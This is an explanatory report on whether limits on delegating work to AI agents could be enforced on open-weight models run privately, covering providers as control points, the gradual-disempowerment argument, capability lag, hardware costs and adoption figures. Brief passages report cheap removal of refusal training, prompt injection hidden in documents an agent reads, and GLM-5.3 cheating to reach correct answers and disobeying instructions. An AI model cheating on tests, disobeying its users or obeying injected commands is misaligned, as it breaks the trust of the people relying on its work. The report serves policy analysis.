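# Open-Weight Models and Privately Run AI Agents: Could Limits on Delegation Reach Them?

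## What changes when an AI agent has no provider?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has posted its weights online for anyone to download. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights, enough hardware and some free software can run the model without asking permission. Meta, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released open-weight models. A closed model's weights stay on servers run by its developer or by hosts the developer has licensed, and customers send requests to those servers over the internet.

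Lawmakers who wrote the first AI rules could mostly assume that a company stood between the model and its user. People now use models to carry out work as well as to answer questions, and some researchers want governments to limit how much work and how many decisions people hand over to AI. But someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has no company in between, and it is unclear how a limit would reach them.

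### From weights to a working agent

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" to the common term "open source" because most releases leave out the training data and training code. Someone who downloads such a model can run and alter it but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Tse and colleagues also point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never recall them afterwards.

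Running a trained model to get output is called inference. It takes far less computing than training, so people who could never afford to train a large model can still use one. However, Tse and colleagues note that the biggest open-weight models still require substantial computing power and expertise.

On its own, a language model only produces text from text. It becomes an agent when someone runs it inside a program that carries out the instructions in its output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans, works through multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight".

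Suppose a furniture wholesaler with sixty staff sets up an agent to handle supplier invoices. An ordinary program sends the model a standing instruction (pay valid invoices on time, query the rest), the text of a new invoice, and a list of tools to search the purchase orders, read the warehouse's delivery records, email a supplier, or enter a payment with the bank. The model's output specifies one of these tools and its inputs. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and sends everything back to the model for another round.

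Say the invoice bills the wholesaler for forty chairs. In the first round, the agent looks up the purchase order, which shows forty. In the second, it looks up the delivery record, which shows thirty-six. In the third, it emails the supplier to ask for a corrected bill. When the reply arrives, the loop starts again, and this time the agent pays for thirty-six chairs. Much of the skill here lies outside the model. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that an agent's capability lies as much in the surrounding program, with its tools and memory, as in the model itself. The wholesaler could replace the model and keep the rest.

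*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as passing on authority and responsibility as well as splitting up a task. In the invoice case, whether the wholesaler has delegated its payments depends on one setting in the program. If a clerk has to approve each payment before it goes to the bank, a person still decides. If the program sends payments straight to the bank and the clerk reads a summary at the end of the month, the wholesaler has delegated the decision in the sense that matters for regulation. The paper also separates tasks whose effects someone can undo, such as drafting an email, from those with lasting effects, such as sending one or executing a trade. A payment to a fraudster's account has lasting effects, so payment is the natural place to require a human check. But that check is set by a line in the wholesaler's own software, which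 might take a minute to change.

### Four places to run the same agent

A provider is a company that runs a model and sells access to it. The wholesaler can use one or do without, and has four main arrangements to choose from.

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Outsiders who can see the agent's work | Outsiders who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through a provider | Servers of the developer or a licensed host | The provider | The provider, or the developer by withdrawing the model |
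| Open-weight model through a provider | Servers of any company that offers the model | The provider, but not a developer that only published the weights | The provider, until the wholesaler moves to another |
| Self-hosting on rented cloud machines | Machines that the wholesaler rents | The cloud company, which knows the customer and the machines but does not normally read the content | The cloud company, by ending the rental |
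| Privately run agent | Machines that the wholesaler owns | Nobody who handles the computation | Nobody who handles the computation |

With a closed model, every round of the loop sends the invoice and the proposed payment to the provider. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a review of the research on AI that people run on their own devices, calls such companies clear points of control because they can monitor use, enforce safety rules and cut off customers who break their terms. However, Tse and colleagues observe that even closed providers see little of what customers finally do with a model. The provider would see output proposing a payment, but not whether a clerk then clicked "approve", because that happens in the wholesaler's program. A sign-off rule would therefore be hard to enforce through the provider alone, even where a provider exists.

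To a wholesaler, using a hosted open-weight model looks much like using a closed one until the provider refuses service. Sokhansanj gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Its full version needs several servers, but any company in any country may host it. A wholesaler that loses its account with one host can look for the identical model at another, or download the weights.

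When the wholesaler rents machines, it runs the model itself, but someone else owns the building and the chips. Drawing on earlier work, Ansari describes cloud companies as possible intermediaries for government, able to keep customer records and enforce rules. He rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the inference stage and found that fifteen already had commercial technology to support them. But his ratings rest on evidence from four commercial vendors and hold only when the company deploying the model cooperates, and he counts models on local hardware as a gap in coverage.

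The label "open-weight" reveals little about who monitors a model's use. In August 2025, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for download and, on the same day, through Microsoft's cloud service. Customers could let Microsoft run the models or run them themselves on rented or purchased machines. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a government can even run them on classified networks with no internet connection, no relationship with OpenAI and no usage policy to negotiate.

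Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a downloaded copy keeps that restraint until someone removes it. Sokhansanj cites one team that stripped nearly all the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200, and another that needed a hundred examples and an hour on a single consumer graphics card. Refusal training hardly matters for limits on delegation, because it targets harmful requests such as those for malware, and developers have no reason to extend it to ordinary tasks such as invoicing.

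By buying its own machines, the wholesaler removes every outside party that handles the computation, but it still has its bank, suppliers and staff. In arguments about open models, people often conflate using an open-weight model, running it oneself, and being out of the law's reach. Customers of a hosted open-weight model use it without running it themselves. Whether running a model oneself puts a firm out of the law's reach is an empirical question.

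### Why limit an agent that harms nobody?

A regulator would find little to object to in the invoice agent. Suppliers get the right amount, and the wholesaler saves on wages. The case for limiting such delegation anyway comes from an argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) about what happens when nearly everyone does it.

They start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But they argue that the bigger reason is that these institutions cannot function without people. Companies need workers, and wages have taken a steady 60% or so of US output for over a century. Consumer spending, much of it from those wages, makes up around 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. An institution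 that needs people has a reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content, whatever its leaders think of them.

If AI can do the same work for less money, a wholesaler that keeps a clerk involved in every payment has higher costs than a rival whose AI agent pays alone. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they can no longer compete. As this spreads, less income goes to workers and more to whoever owns the AI. The state then collects its taxes from AI profits and depends less on its citizens. The paper compares this to oil-rich countries whose governments can ignore public opinion because they do not need the public's taxes. People may keep the vote but have much less leverage over the government.

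Two things make the drift harder to stop. First, markets and states already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff would. Second, institutions influence one another. Companies that gain from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which weakens the politics that might have restrained them. Kulveit and colleagues count the end state, in which people can no longer command resources or influence what happens to them, as an existential catastrophe even if nobody intended it.

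All of this can happen while each AI system does exactly what its user wants, which is why the argument makes general limits attractive. The invoice agent would pass a safety test and comply with a law against harmful uses, because the damage comes from the total amount of delegation. To slow that total, a rule has to cover a great many individually harmless delegations.

The same competition makes holdouts a problem. If every other wholesaler must keep a clerk in the loop, the rule gives an advantage to the one that ignores it. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the more value a limit gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and that countries that hold back may find that the most powerful economies are those where people have the least say. They expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The obvious way for a firm to evade a limit that providers enforce would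 be to run agents on its own machines. Still, the argument is about total effects, so it can hold despite some evasion. A few thousand hobbyists with unsupervised agents would not change how a state raises its taxes. Evasion becomes serious when the firms that evade a limit undercut those that comply and push them to evade it too.

Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives and do not measure the drift they describe. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their argument allows only for feedback that makes matters worse and depicts a society sliding towards catastrophe with no real opposition. He argues that people organise and fight back, and that technologies have changed course because of it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the drift and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because companies that gain from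 replacing people can use their economic power to shape the policies and public opinion that might have held them back. Neither side can prove its forecast. Jedlička's objection weakens the claim that the slide is likely more than it weakens the proposed mechanism, and a limit on delegation would be one example of the resistance he expects.

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* also does not depend on open weights, because a clerk replaced by AI loses the job whichever server the model runs on. Tse and colleagues leave systemic risks out of their framework because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes those risks worse than closed release does. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind that framework, publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in the answer, but *Gradual Disempowerment* gives no reason to disagree on this point. Some people hold that open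 weights protect the public by spreading power beyond a handful of companies. For limits on delegation, the trouble with open weights is that they make the limits harder to enforce.

### What a limit could look like

The bluntest limit on delegation is a ban on certain uses. A law might forbid agents to release payments or dismiss employees. To enforce it, an inspector has to establish that an agent took a forbidden action.

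A sign-off rule would let the agent prepare payments but require a person to approve them, perhaps only those above €5,000. The inspector would need to know that the person actually reviewed each payment before approving it. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one expert can oversee before tiring and making more errors. A clerk who approves four hundred payments an hour meets the requirement on paper without checking any of them.

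A quota would cap the amount of delegation, for instance at half of a firm's invoices. It needs a unit that firms cannot game, and agents are awkward to count because a furniture wholesaler could split one into ten or merge ten into one. A tax would let the wholesaler delegate at a price. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on revenue generated by AI, with the money going to households and to keeping people at work in key sectors. Someone would then have to decide how much of the wholesaler's revenue its invoice agent had generated, and there is no obvious way to do that.

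No general limit on delegation exists today. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight only for particular high-risk uses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk remained voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into law. The numerical thresholds that governments have adopted apply to training. The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Ansari compared that threshold with a revoked American order and an emerging British code, and found that none of the three regulates inference. Standards for agents are even less developed. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) takes a new initiative at the US standards agency NIST as a sign that they are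 still being written, and finds that regulators let the institutions that use agents decide how to oversee them.

### The claim that nobody could enforce it

Sokhansanj puts the case against enforcement most directly, writing that "regulatory frameworks cannot address decentralized systems as deployment becomes invisible". This is a strong claim, though softer than the one in an earlier version that had not been peer reviewed. That version, *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), said the frameworks "collapse".

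He gives several reasons. Existing rules assume that an identifiable organisation controls access to the model, but none does when the model runs on a private computer. Borders offer little protection, because someone can get a model past even China's internet controls with a single download or a disk in their luggage. Licence terms are effective mainly when a provider can cut off customers who break them. To tell lawful local use from unlawful, the authorities would have to monitor personal computers, which he considers impractical and a violation of individual rights.

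These points are strongest for the cases Sokhansanj has in mind: disinformation, deepfakes, malware and biological design. In May 2025 he also ran a small test, asking various models for election disinformation. The cloud models refused, except for one that complied about American elections but not French ones, while the models on his laptop generally complied. When he asked for violent content, most of the laptop models refused too, and the exception was one whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Sokhansanj does not present the test as rigorous, and because he ran different models in the cloud and on his laptop, it cannot show how much it matters where a model runs. He also acknowledges that evidence on the misuse of local AI is limited, partly because such misuse is hard to trace.

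Sokhansanj's claim also applies mainly to privately run agents. He says that open models in data centres require investment and a physical presence that make oversight easier, so hosted use and rented machines largely fall outside it. His examples of private use mostly involve people who want to hide what they make, whereas a business that delegates its invoices has to deal with banks, suppliers and tax inspectors in its own name. His conclusion carries over to limits on delegation only if a regulator must see the computation to enforce them. An inspector who wants to know whether a wholesaler pays its bills without a human check might learn more by asking the accounts clerk than by examining the computation.

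## How capable are the agents that people can run on their own hardware?

A firm gains little from evading a limit on delegation if the agent it runs privately does the work badly. The best open-weight models need a server to run and trail the best closed models by a few months. Models that fit on a single gaming graphics card trail by more, probably six months to a year. Open-weight models also tend to fall further behind on long tasks, which matter most for an agent that works unsupervised.

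### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by counting the months from when a closed model first reached a score to when an open-weight model matched it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores about 126. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points.

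The scores behind these averages are rough. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier. But Epoch's range of uncertainty for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months before Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.5, released three days after it. The change from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that the gap is growing.

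In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) gives a newer measurement of the lag, from 3 December, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, had reached the same score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By December the lag had grown to 93 days because a month had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

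Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. For hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's hacking index and found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the later figure does not show that the gap widened again.

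A three-month lag can also mean a large difference in ability, because closed models sometimes improve abruptly. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that another Artificial Analysis index gave Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in November and Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 47. It also reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of closed models. Raschka's later reading does not yet support that forecast.

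Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains the lag mainly by computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Developers with less computing power can partly catch up by training on the outputs of closed models, which is called distillation. Epoch guesses that distillation has the same effect as multiplying their computing power several times, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. If the lag stays roughly constant, the models people can run privately will keep improving about as fast as the closed ones while staying a few months behind.

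For many tasks the lag eventually stops mattering. Once a model can reliably match invoices against delivery records, a wholesaler has no pressing need for a better one. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises work by the analyst firm RedMonk, which argues that users care whether a model is good enough to be useful. RedMonk suggests the Anthropic and OpenAI models of November 2025 as one marker of that level, and judges that open-weight models reached it in April 2026, or by July at the latest.

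### What fits on one gaming card

Most of the models in these comparisons are far too big for an ordinary computer. To run at full speed, a model needs its weights to fit in the memory of the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does the calculations. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 GB and does not fit.

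Users get round this with quantisation, which rounds each weight to fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight takes half a byte, so 27 billion weights take 13.5 GB. A trillion weights still take 500 GB, which would require sixteen such cards, not counting the memory needed to process text.

| Number of weights | Memory at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Fits a 32 GB card at 4 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
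| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | Yes |
| 35 billion | 70 GB | 35 GB | 17.5 GB | Yes |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB | No |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | No |

Rounding loses some information. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the model at 8 bits and still reproduced its developer's results on a science test and a mathematics test. This suggests that rounding to 8 bits does little harm, but rounding to 4 bits is much coarser, and small errors that don't affect one exam answer might add up over a long task.

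Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the weights into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token (a chunk of text, on average a little shorter than a word). Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only 55 billion at a time, which cuts the computation by a factor of twenty. The design does not reduce the memory required, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them must be available. Users can keep the idle experts in the computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs more slowly.

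The card also needs room for the model's working memory, which holds intermediate results for every token so that the model does not have to process the whole text again each time it writes a new token. A model with 64 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number, needs about 0.26 megabytes per token, or 26 GB for a text of 100,000 tokens. That is too much to fit on the card alongside 13.5 GB of weights. Rounding the stored numbers to 8 bits halves the working memory to 13 GB, and then both fit. Some newer designs store much less.

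Working memory is a particular problem for agents because the text they have to keep in it grows with every round. Once the wholesaler's agent has read a few hundred delivery records, the program may have to drop or summarise the earlier ones, and a summary could leave out the fact that four chairs never arrived.

Open-weight models therefore divide into those that people can run at home and those that need a server. @IT reports that Alibaba, for instance, offers a 27-billion-weight model under a permissive licence and a 2.4-trillion-weight one under a licence that restricts commercial use. RedMonk considers Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, too large to run locally in practice. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre GPUs. A firm that buys its own server can still run an agent on one of these larger models entirely privately. But a server with several data-centre GPUs costs far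 more than a gaming card, and most individuals and many small firms can't afford one.

### The lag on a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on an RTX 5090, a graphics card then priced under $2,500, trailed the best models of any kind by 6 to 12 months. It used four measures: GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across many subjects; LMArena, which ranks models by which of two answers people prefer; and the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests.

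One pair of models from Epoch's data illustrates the lag. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-weight model that LG released in July 2025, scored 74 on GPQA Diamond, 82 on MMLU-Pro and 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1, released seven months earlier, scored 75, 84 and 52. GPT-5, released a few weeks after EXAONE, scored 85, 87 and 69. On MMLU-Pro alone, EXAONE seemed to have almost caught up with GPT-5, but it was far behind on the combined index.

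Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Its later essay on distillation shows that the gap between small and large models can also depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek trained a series of small models on the outputs of its large model R1. The version with 7 billion weights scored 93% on a set of mathematics problems, against 97% for R1, but only 49% on GPQA, against 72% for R1. The version with 32 billion weights scored 62% on GPQA. Small distilled models can copy some skills almost completely while losing much of the large model's knowledge.

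Epoch's list of its work on open models, which runs to the end of October 2026, includes no newer measurement for gaming cards, but Epoch's May 2026 data allow a rough update. The data include Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash from February 2026, which Epoch labels as the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size needs 17.5 GB of memory. Qwen 3.5 Flash scores 144.9 on the ECI, slightly below the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, which came out ten months earlier. That fits the old range of a 6 to 12 month lag. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in the same month as the Qwen model, scored 12 points higher than it, while the average gap for the best open-weight models is 8 points.

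This estimate is uncertain. Epoch's uncertainty range for the Qwen model is 141 to 151, which would allow a lag from about three months to more than a year. Alibaba may also host the model at higher precision than a gaming card could handle. Google and Alibaba have released new small models since February, and the lag may now be shorter if those improved faster than the closed models did.

### Long tasks and reliability

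An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. This calculation assumes that every error is fatal, but a good agent notices and repairs some of its mistakes. Still, it explains why two models with similar scores on short questions can perform very differently on long tasks.

In AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was further behind closed models on a long task than on short ones. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI then had the models attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months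 older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been one of the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks. It also cannot tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not keep up a long plan.

CAISI found a similar pattern in software work. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on GPQA Diamond. CAISI also has its own test, in which a model rewrites a whole program in another programming language and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on that test, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI has not published the test, so developers cannot tune their models to it, which makes it better evidence than GPQA of how a model would handle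 a firm's own work.

On public tests of agents, open-weight models look stronger. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, combined four such tests, covering programming, online research and customer service in banking. Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 in six. In the previous generation of models, open developers took 8.5 months to catch up. Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Fable 5 on the combined measure, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better surrounding software and partly to how easily developers can train on tasks that resemble public tests. Given their preference and the results of CAISI's unpublished test, the gap in useful work is probably wider than the public scores suggest.

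Closed models are also far from reliable on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. Privately run agents will probably also become dependable at routine checking well before they can take over a skilled job.

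Unreliability also hinders criminals less than it hinders the ordinary firms whose delegation a general limit would mostly cover. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker can tolerate many failures for one success and can easily tell when an attack works, whereas a wholesaler whose agent pays the wrong supplier may never recover the money.

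A firm also needs an agent that follows its instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 carried out some multi-stage attacks but disobeyed its instructions in separate tests. Outsiders can also interfere by hiding commands in an email or document that the agent will read. CAISI found that none of the publicly known attacks of this kind worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new ones, however, it appeared to succeed sooner against GLM-5.2 than against closed American models. The wholesaler's agent would be exposed to such attacks because it would read invoices from strangers all day.

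Anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can also remove the refusals that its developer trained into it.

The open-weight models in these long tests all normally run on servers. A 27-billion-parameter model on a gaming card would probably do worse. The August 2025 finding of a 6 to 12 month lag cannot be used to estimate how much worse, because it is based mostly on tests of single answers.

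### The software and the daily cost

A private agent also needs a program to run the loop around the model. OpenClaw, a free program that spread quickly in early 2026, is one of the best known. A user installs it on their computer, connects it to their email, files and messaging apps, and gives it instructions by chat message. It can then keep working in the background. The user also chooses the model. OpenClaw can send each round of the loop to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to a service that hosts open-weight models, or to a model on the same computer.

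An agent on somebody's own computer may therefore still have a provider, as the wholesaler's would if it connected OpenClaw to Claude. Download figures for such programs overstate the number of privately run agents, and they do not show by how much. The popularity of open-weight models does not show that people run them at home either, because hosting companies also run these models for customers. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

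The cost of keeping one agent busy all day is modest either way. Suppose an agent works through 2,000 rounds in a day, one every 43 seconds, and reads 50,000 tokens in each. That is 100 million tokens, the limit for one run in AISI's network tests. AISI estimated that a run of that size cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The wholesaler's agent needs much less text per round. If an invoice takes ten rounds of 5,000 tokens, 100 million tokens would cover 2,000 invoices.

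A $2,500 gaming card that lasts three years costs $2.28 a day. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts, so running it at maximum power for a full day uses 13.8 kilowatt-hours, which costs $2.76 at an assumed price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is about $5 a day, not counting the rest of the computer.

The card's speed limits how much work it can do for that money. To write each token, it has to read all the weights in use from its memory, and Nvidia says it can read 1,792 GB a second. With 13.5 GB of weights, that allows at most about 130 tokens a second, and real speeds are lower. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion weights at a time reads only a ninth as much, which is why such models suit home computers. Even so, one card would cover only a small part of what the heaviest users delegate. OpenAI says that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in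 October, at list prices.

On these figures, a hosted DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is too large to run on the card, costs less than a quarter as much per day as the card. The comparison may differ for firms with more work to spread over their machines, but someone who runs a single agent at home is mostly paying for privacy and freedom from a provider's rules.

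## How much work do firms already give to models they run themselves?

Nobody has directly measured how much work firms give to models they run themselves. By August 2026, open-weight models were processing more than half of the tokens on two services that forward requests to AI models, but providers were hosting those models. The scattered evidence on self-hosting suggests that it is much rarer and appeals most to large or heavily regulated firms. Most firms that switch to open-weight models want to cut their bills, and they can usually do that without running the models themselves.

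### What the common figures count

The US cloud company Vercel runs a gateway, a service that forwards requests from customers' software to the models they choose, so it can count the tokens that go to each model. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) puts the open-weight share at 11% of tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June, on under 4% of spending. The next edition, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), gives 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending for July. Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026) reports that the share of tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% by August 2026.

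For these shares, Vercel counts only the tokens that four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) process as hosts of their own models. It leaves out open-weight models that other companies host, such as Google's Gemma, so it understates hosted open-weight use. It also leaves out models that firms run on their own servers.

OpenRouter, another gateway, shows a similar rise, also in hosted use. Open models accounted for 58% of its American users' AI use in August 2026, up from 10% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*.

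Surveys of companies give much lower figures. In mid-2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers and found that 13% of AI workloads used open models, down from 19% six months earlier. By December the share had fallen to 11% in a later Menlo survey, according to AIgazine. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) questioned about 500 American decision-makers for that survey, which appeared in Menlo's annual report on AI in business. They estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the market.

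The fall from 13% to 11% may not be real. Menlo's mid-year figure measures the share of workloads, while its December figure approximates the share of spending. Open models are cheap, so their share of spending would be smaller than their share of workloads even if nobody had changed models. Menlo also owns part of Anthropic, which benefits if businesses think open models are losing ground, but it has invested in OpenRouter too, which benefits if they think open models are gaining ground.

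Menlo's surveys predate the rise of 2026, but more recent estimates from outside the gateways are also low. Mint's *Why AT&T Is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* reports that in August 2026 the research firm Gartner put open models at under 10% of business use cases and expected them to pass 50% within two years. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) cites the lead economist at Ramp, which handles business expenses and can see what its customers pay for. He in turn described spending on open-weight models as growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate. An executive at the consultancy PwC told Kulp that he did not yet see firms using them at scale. In the same month, open-weight models briefly reached 62% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway.

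Gateways and surveys cover different customers. Gateway users have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, and gateway data omit companies that buy directly from Anthropic. Ramp's data have a different gap, because a firm that runs a free model on its own servers pays for hardware and electricity, and neither payment looks like spending on an open-weight model.

Tokens are also a poor measure of work. Back-office agents, the category closest to the wholesaler's invoice agent, used 5% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in June but accounted for 14% of the spending. Anthropic received at least 72% of that spending. In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens used for coding, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. Firms seem to send bulk work to cheap open-weight models and keep closed ones for jobs where mistakes have serious consequences. That may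 be changing, because almost all of July's growth in open-weight spending went to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which their developers built for long agent tasks.

Few surveys come close to measuring self-hosting. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and the software organisation Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Of those who used open models, 51% had them in production, meaning in software that people rely on. That is about 40% of all the developers surveyed, compared with 45% for closed models. The results do not separate developers who run a model themselves from those who call one over the internet, but many complained about deployment and infrastructure, which suggests that a good number run their own.

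In October 2025, the analyst firm Omdia asked 400 respondents more directly about location. TechTarget's *IT orgs face tricky cost calculus for self-hosted AI inference* reports that 18% named running AI on their own premises as a top way to reduce its cost. This figure measures the share of respondents, not the share of work, so a firm with one small model on one machine counts as much as a bank with three data centres.

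Download counts are even less informative. AT&T, the American telecommunications company, has published OTel, a model it adapted for running phone networks. Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy* reports around 28 million downloads of the first version, far more than the number of organisations that run a phone network. Automated systems probably account for many of the downloads, since they often fetch a fresh copy of a model each time they start.

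### AT&T and BNP Paribas

AT&T is one of the best-documented cases of a large firm moving to open-weight models. It processed 27 billion tokens a day in March 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Said It Generated 5x Return on AI Investment* (2026), and 45 billion by August. Open models accounted for 20% of its AI use in May and about 40% in September. Infostart, a Hungarian news site relaying a Financial Times article, reports that the company wants to raise that share to 70% within a year.

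Open models now summarise all of AT&T's customer service calls, and agents based on OTel look for the causes of network faults. The company's software estimates how hard each request is and sends it to the cheapest model that can handle it. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* reports that sending employees' requests to cheaper models lowered the quality of results by only 2%.

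It is unclear how much of this AT&T runs on its own machines. Its chief data officer, Andy Markus, told the Wall Street Journal, in the article Mint carried, that he expects a mix of cloud-hosted models and open models on the company's own hardware. But some of AT&T's heaviest open-weight use took place on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft's *First-of-its-kind telecom AI deployment* describes AT&T using about 530 GPUs in Microsoft's cloud, where one open model, Phi-4, processed around 700 billion tokens a month, or 23 billion a day. That is more than 40% of AT&T's 45 billion, so the company's totals probably leave this work out or cover a different period.

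The French bank BNP Paribas has gone further, with a project lasting several years to move from partly cloud-based AI to models and machines entirely under its control, which its engineers described at a 2026 conference. TechTarget reports that the bank processes about 1.5 billion tokens a day, runs servers in three data centres and serves more than 150,000 users. BNP Paribas says its AI platform offers open-source models alongside models from the French developer Mistral. Some of the Mistral models may be closed models licensed by the bank, in which case self-hosting does not always involve open weights.

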